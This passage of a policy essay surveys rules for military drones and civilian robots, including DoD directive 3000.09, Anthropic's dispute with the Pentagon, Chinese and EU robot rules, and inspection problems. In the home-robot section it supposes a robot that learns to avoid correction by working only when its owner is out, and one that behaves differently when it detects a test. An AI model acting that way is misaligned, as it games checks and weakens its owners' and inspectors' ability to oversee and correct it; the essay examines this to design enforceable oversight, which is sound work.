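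Software can also take over much of the choice of targets without flying anything. Programs that recognise possible targets in drone video are now routine in Ukraine. Far from the front, language models help staff sort through intelligence. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Even with many officers working in parallel, some approvals at that rate may be little more than agreeing with a list. A person can also approve the wrong target because the data are wrong. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date.

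CSIS therefore wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. This is sensible for the same reason that a restriction on a household robot has to cover the language model that operates it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A drone that only finishes its flight to a target that the pilot picked doesn't meet this definition. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives wire-guided ones as an example, so it may not apply to a cable drone flown by hand.

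The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. Its requirements are also weaker than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive bans no autonomous weapons, although most need a demanding review by senior officials. It also noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. Yet in 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley has exercised judgment without being in the loop for any particular tank.

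On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, about three months after the deadline. Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that specifies what the phrase requires. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene, end the attack and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selected its targets. The House version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide.

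Jamming exposes a gap in these requirements, because a weapon can include a way to end the attack that stops working once the enemy blocks the signal. The rule would need to cover what the drone does after that. It could, for example, let the drone continue only towards a target that a person had already approved, within a set distance and for a set number of seconds, and then require it to abandon the attack. These limits don't depend on the link, and they are the same kinds of limit that suit a kitchen robot.

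A rule also needs people to apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

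### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures never before used against a prominent American technology company.

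The Pentagon holds that the law limits what soldiers may do and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. *Defining Autonomy* adds that the government should own software this important so that it doesn't depend on a company's chief executive. These are reasonable points about who should govern an army. But the directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" can include them. The developer may also know better than the buyer how often its model mistakes one thing for another.

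A supplier's refusal would have made little difference to the drones in Ukraine, because Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on their own recordings from the front. No company can withdraw a model that anyone can copy. A supplier has more influence over the large models that staff use to choose targets, as long as the army has no equally good alternative.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

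Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. The members did not agree to negotiate a treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to finish by the end of 2026.

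Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a vote of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which needs only a majority.

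The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that steers itself to a tank after losing its radio link would probably fall under the restrictions. A drone that pursues a soldier this way is harder to classify, because a person chose the target but software carried out the pursuit. Experts will have to settle such cases before a ban can have much effect, since armies already have the software.

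### Whether competition removes every limit

The argument from military competition is that no army can keep a restriction that makes it lose battles. If one side lets its drones act without a link and they hit their targets several times as often, the other side has to follow or lose, whatever it promised beforehand. Gwern made a similar argument about markets, but a company that keeps its human supervisors loses only money. *Defining Autonomy* applies the argument to the United States and claims that it can't keep up with Russia by deliberating. Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the team setting it up aims for a first operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

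The war in Ukraine supports the argument as it applies to steering. Jamming made human steering useless at the decisive moment, and both armies handed steering to software where they had it. The war gives less support to the claim that every restriction must go. Drones connected by cable succeeded with a person in full control, and people mostly kept choosing the targets through years of desperate fighting, presumably because they were better at it and because a drone that picks its own targets near the front may pick its own side's vehicles.

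Defenders of limits reply that states have kept limits on other weapons. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them in battle. Nearly every country has joined the ban on chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, although Syria's government had used such weapons in its civil war. Anti-personnel mines are a closer parallel, because they also attack without an operator. Many countries gave them up under a 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia.

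These examples suggest that limits last when a weapon adds little to what an army can already do. A ban on letting software steer the last few hundred metres would therefore be unlikely to last. Requiring a person to choose each target would weaken an army much less today, but the disadvantage would grow once software could identify targets better than a tired pilot with a poor video image. The Senate committee's draft also forbids AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. That ban is probably easier to keep, since few leaders would want to give up that decision.

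Compliance is harder to check than it is with gas or mines. Inspectors can count shells, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that determines whether the software waits for approval. The target-selection records the committee wants would let an American commander check afterwards whether a person picked each target. Russia couldn't inspect those records and would have to trust what the Pentagon said about them.

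## Rules that require people to stay in charge of robots

Several governments are also writing rules to keep people in charge of civilian robots. As with drones, these rules work only if inspectors can tell whether a maker has followed them. Inspectors can measure a robot's speed and stopping time, but they have no instrument that measures its goals.

### The British principles of 2010

In September 2010 two British research councils brought together experts in robotics, law and the arts, who drew up five principles. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design one mainly to harm people, except for national security. People, not robots, are responsible for what robots do. Robots are products and should be safe. Makers shouldn't use a robot's apparent feelings to exploit vulnerable users. Finally, people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The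 principles were advice and never became law.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the rules, defended the same view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), arguing that people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by choosing how the robots learn. She also feared that treating robots as persons would let companies blame the machine and would draw people's concern away from one another. The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), objects to the comparison with slavery, partly because owning slaves corrupts the owners, and Bryson herself came to regret the word "slaves". Tony Prescott, in *Robots Are Not Just Tools* (2017), suggests that some robots may belong in a new category, since people form relationships with them that they don't form with ordinary tools.

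Bryson's claim about learning is doubtful. The engineers who rewarded the kitchen robot for bare tables chose how it learned, but not the goal that led it to put the flowers in the bin. Her view still holds as a rule about responsibility, because the engineers should answer for the flowers, but it doesn't prevent the robot from having the goal.

Legislators have since adopted the part about responsibility. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 British law that makes a company responsible for a car while it drives itself. The European Union requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates alone.

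### China's guidelines and a standard nobody has written yet

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry released ethical guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. According to Global Times, robots must remain under human supervision and authorization at all times, and people must be able to pause, adjust or terminate them. Developers of highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning, must also mark where the robot's own decisions end and the supervisor's authority begins, and set points that require human confirmation.

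These requirements come close to restricting robots to tool use, but they aren't binding. The ethics subcommittee that wrote the guidelines offers them to researchers "for reference" (*People's Daily*, 2026). They could still gain some force through ethics reviews of research projects. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that ten government departments issued a separate pilot guideline for such reviews in the spring.

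Most of the guidelines concern a robot's conduct. The authorization requirement limits who can set a robot to work, but not how broad the task may be, so an owner could authorize a robot to keep the house in order indefinitely. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that developers should judge how risky a robot is, and how closely people should supervise it, by its degree of autonomy. This refers to autonomy in how a robot carries out its task, so an obedient robot that cleans a whole house alone could get stricter supervision than a less able one that has picked up a goal of its own.

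The one real limit on goals is that developers may not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment an objective for the robot to optimize. This rule addresses a practical concern, because a company that sells subscriptions might well want its robot to pursue those objectives. But it doesn't restrict goals that the robot might develop by itself.

The guidelines also require developers to monitor how a robot's learning affects people's ability to supervise it, and to keep its behaviour within what people can supervise, Xinhua reported. Li Tao of Nankai University told *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) that supervision means a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, a stop button is not enough unless the person supervising the robot also knows when to press it.

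Two days later the industry ministry proposed a *mandatory* national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots. Mandatory standards bind makers in China, who may not sell products that fail to meet them. However, the ministry has not published a draft. It asked for comments, from 3 to 9 December, on its plan to write one. Xinhua lists what the standard would contain:

- a continuous reminder, whenever the robot is on, that it is a robot
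- confirmation by the user before any intimate physical contact
- a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode
- a ban on encouraging emotional dependence
- a unique code for each robot that nobody can alter
- irreversible deletion of a robot's data when its owner scraps it

An inspector could see or test almost everything on this list. Xinhua's summary doesn't cover goals that a robot might acquire through learning. The ministry is also planning eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety, and a draft plan from August calls for at least 100 key standards of all kinds by 2028, according to eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026).

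### Licences to export legged robots

China's newest binding rule on robots controls who can buy them. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence for certain legged robots under Announcement No. 63 (2026) of the commerce ministry and the customs administration. The rule covers walking robots that meet any of seven conditions, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with battery and rated load, reaching 20 kilometres an hour, travelling 15 kilometres or climbing 30 centimetres. The thresholds for speed, distance, jumping and climbing are higher for robots with wheels on their legs. The ministry's reason is that armies can use such robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026).

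Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless someone can combine them into a controlled machine, so most humanoids need no licence. But the controls also cover software and technology designed for all types of legged robot, including technology for deciding on tasks and coordinating swarms. A company could therefore ship a humanoid's body without a licence but need one to share how its planner works. This makes sense if the planner is more dangerous than the body, but customs officers will find it much harder to identify task-decision technology in a file than to inspect a robot. Once a foreign buyer has the machine, the licence does not restrict it to any particular task.

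### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding, unlike the Chinese guidelines, and will apply generally from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Perlo and colleagues quote its central requirement, that such a machine "shall not...perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

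The "defined task" requirement comes closest of all these rules to a binding limit on what a robot may pursue. The maker defines the task, and so decides how restrictive the requirement is. "Place brackets on this tray" excludes nearly everything else, but "household chores" is so broad that a robot throwing away flowers is arguably tidying. The requirement also applies to actions, so a robot with an unwanted goal complies as long as that goal calls only for permitted actions.

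People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues ask what this means for a highly autonomous robot, since it could involve adjusting the robot's movements as it works or sending it a software update. It's also unclear whether the owner, the maker or the state should be watching. Makers must also keep data on safety-related decisions available for a year. Perlo and colleagues think this contradicts the EU's AI Act, which requires at least six months, but a maker that keeps the data for a year satisfies both.

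The AI Act also requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them for human oversight, so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them, and stop them safely. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but another law postponed them. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The law that postponed the duties also amended the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker has to work out which law governs which part of its machine.

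### American rules and international standards

The United States has relied mostly on general law for robots outside transport. Workplace inspectors can act against a dangerous robot under an employer's general duty to keep workers safe. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of household robots, but makers don't need its approval before selling them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework is voluntary. Under a proposed federal programme, makers of driverless cars would share details of training and oversight. Perlo and colleagues thought in 2025 that this could serve as a model for other robots, but they couldn't say which agency would run it. The import restrictions of July 2026 depend on where a robot comes from, regardless of what it does.

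Technical standards fill part of the gap. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers risk assessment, safety functions and stopping for industrial robots. A 2016 ISO specification for robots that share a space with workers suggests force limits for contact with each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand pressed against a surface and 65 newtons for the face. Anyone with a force gauge can check whether a robot stays within these limits. ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those that care for people.

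All these standards work best for a machine that becomes safe when it stops. In 2025, ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall over without power. It covers industrial workplaces, so even when finished, it would not settle what a two-legged robot should do in a kitchen.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. They also leave the choice of goal to the user, since their purpose is to prevent injury whatever the robot is doing.

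### A home robot that learns from its owner

A robot that does kitchen chores might adjust its network every night, using its owner's thanks and corrections from that day. After a few weeks, it could learn that nobody corrects work done in an empty house and start leaving the dishes until its owner goes out. She never asked for this and may not notice, because the dishes are clean when she comes home. The robot would have acquired an autonomous goal, avoiding correction, that weakens her control over everything else it learns.

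| Requirement | What an inspector can do | Does the robot pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies itself as a robot (China) | Look at the marking | Yes |
| A person can stop it (China, AI Act) | Press the button during a chore | Yes |
| Stays in its movement space (Machinery Regulation) | Measure where it goes | Yes |
| Keeps to its defined task (Machinery Regulation) | Compare its chores with the manual | Yes, because washing up is its task |
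| Asks for confirmation at set points (Chinese guidelines) | Start a chore that should trigger a request | Yes, if washing up isn't one of those points |
| Learning doesn't take it beyond human supervision (Chinese guidelines) | Look for patterns over several weeks | No |

Only the non-binding guidelines address this problem. An inspector who visited for an afternoon would miss it, because the robot doesn't wash dishes while someone is with it. Comparing the robot's working hours with the owner's would reveal the pattern. The European record might not show it, because that record covers only safety decisions, which don't include when to wash dishes.

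An opinion article in Fair Observer on governing AI with a body recommends keeping records of overrides and near misses as well as accidents. An override log would help here by showing fewer corrections each week, though the maker might advertise that decline as proof that the robot was getting better.

### Whether anyone can inspect a goal

A ban on autonomous goals would be easiest to enforce against goals that designers build in. If designers give a robot a drive to maintain itself, the drive appears in its code or in the score used to train it, and an inspector with access to both can find it. An inspector can check the Chinese ban on optimizing for attachment in the same way. But reading the score doesn't reveal everything the robot learned in training. A company could reward its robot only for being thanked, and the robot might still learn to foster attachment because fond owners say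 thank you more often.

To check for goals that arise in training, the inspector has to stage situations in which the intended goal and a likely wrong one call for different actions, such as a table with flowers on it. About 300 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, but they are weak evidence about situations that nobody thought to stage. A capable robot might also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. People wrote that software deliberately, but a robot that learns to avoid correction could develop similar behavior without anyone intending it.

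Nightly learning makes such tests much less useful. If a maker has sold 10,000 robots and each one's network changes differently overnight, running 300 trials on each would take three million trials a day. The Chinese guidelines call for a new risk assessment after a major technical update, an expansion of functions or a rise in autonomy. A year of nightly learning might amount to all three, even though no single night's learning amounts to any of them.

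Makers could avoid most of this by keeping the network fixed and storing what the robot learns as a list in plain words, such as "glasses go on the top shelf". The owner could read the list and delete entries, and an inspector could test the single network used in every home, along with a sample of the lists. The dish-washing habit would have to appear on the list as something like "wash up when nobody is home", which an owner might question. The robot would lose some skill, because it could learn where the glasses go but not exactly how to pull a sticky drawer.

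Goals that a robot adopts while planning are the hardest to inspect for in advance because they come and go with each task. Inspectors can instead check the limits that keep those goals weak, such as whether an assignment expires on time and whether the robot stops on command even when its plan calls for continuing. A ban on "autonomous goals" would therefore be mostly unenforceable, but inspectors could enforce a ban on built-in drives, unsupervised changes to the network and assignments without an end. Those rules would also prohibit some harmless robots.

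### Who would test the robots

Perlo and colleagues find that nobody is ready to do this work. They think it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer laboratories, which test materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate robots that run on AI. They also find few good tests of such robots' behaviour, vague rules on monitoring after sale, and almost no policy on economic effects. Their study excludes China's rules and was written before China's new guidelines, which also don't provide a laboratory for this work.

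They propose mandatory certification before a robot goes into public use, with a document describing how its developers trained it. They also want more safety research, industry standards while legislation catches up, clearer liability, and plans for large job losses. They don't stress one advantage of liability, which is that a court can make a robot's maker pay for damage without establishing what the robot was trying to do. The maker, who has the training data and the network, is also in the best position to look for bad goals beforehand. But liability works only after provable harm. The owner whose robot waits for her to leave has nothing to sue over, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

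### Liu's argument about slow governance

Liu considers slow government response the greatest risk of embodied AI because it lets every other harm grow. He distinguishes three successive delays: in seeing where robots are used and which tasks they have taken over, in acting on that information, and in helping the workers and regions that lose out. Employment statistics don't capture the tasks lost, since a warehouse worker can lose half of them to robots and still count as employed.

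His four policies follow from this. Large users of robots would report what they use and how it changes people's work. Each company in the chain, from the model's developer to the firm that uses the robot, would answer for the decisions it controls. Funds in the most exposed industries would pay for retraining and wage insurance. Crossing certain thresholds would automatically trigger a response. In his warehouse example, a review starts if robots' working hours rise by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. He says these numbers are only illustrations.

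Most of the reported information concerns jobs, and none of it would show whether a robot avoids correction. But the reports would identify the model version at each site, so if one robot were found to have learned something dangerous, regulators could find others running the same version.

By Liu's measure, a delay ends only with something such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or delivered support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count, so China's two announcements don't end the delay there. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's duties for AI in regulated products will start a little over four years later. Google DeepMind released four versions of Gemini Robotics in the first two and a half years after the Act was adopted.

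Regulating sooner has risks too. Liu himself cites the old dilemma that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects. A detailed rule from 2010 would probably have assumed that programmers write each of a robot's tasks in advance, and makers would now be spending money to comply with it. Rules about stopping robots, keeping records and assigning responsibility stay useful longer because they don't depend on how the robot works.

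### Costs, lost benefits and looser countries

Certification costs small makers the most per robot. If testing one version of a robot costs $1 million, a company that sells 100 has to add $10,000 to each one, half the price of a NEO, while a company that sells 100,000 adds $10. If every major version needs a new certificate, the small company may stop updating its robots or leave the market. Liu would scale the duties to the number of robots in use and the risk they pose. That seems right for reporting, but a badly trained robot can injure someone however few are in use.

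The benefits that people forgo are harder to count. Someone with weak hands who lives alone might gain a great deal from a robot that learned to work in her kitchen, and each month of testing delays that help. Regulators hear about people hurt by robots but seldom about those who went without help. The requirements closest to restricting robots to tool use are probably among the less burdensome, since a stop control and a few confirmations a day would be a small burden to her, and a ban on nightly learning would be a larger one.

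Companies may also move to countries with looser rules, but a household robot has to work where its owner lives. Liu therefore wants duties to depend on where a company sells or uses a robot, so that a company can't avoid them by moving its factory. Countries with looser rules would still have an advantage in development, because companies could collect recordings from homes there and improve their models sooner. Europe's postponement suggests that legislators worry about burdening companies. But China, which ships nearly all the world's humanoids, is preparing mandatory standards for them. It may expect common standards to help its manufacturers because, as eWeek notes, they could make the robots easier to test and deploy at scale.

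A rule tied to the sale of a robot may not cover changes made afterwards. Someone could buy a certified robot and connect it to a newer AI model from abroad that no one has tested on that machine. The speed cap and stop button would still work, but a different model would be interpreting the owner's instructions.
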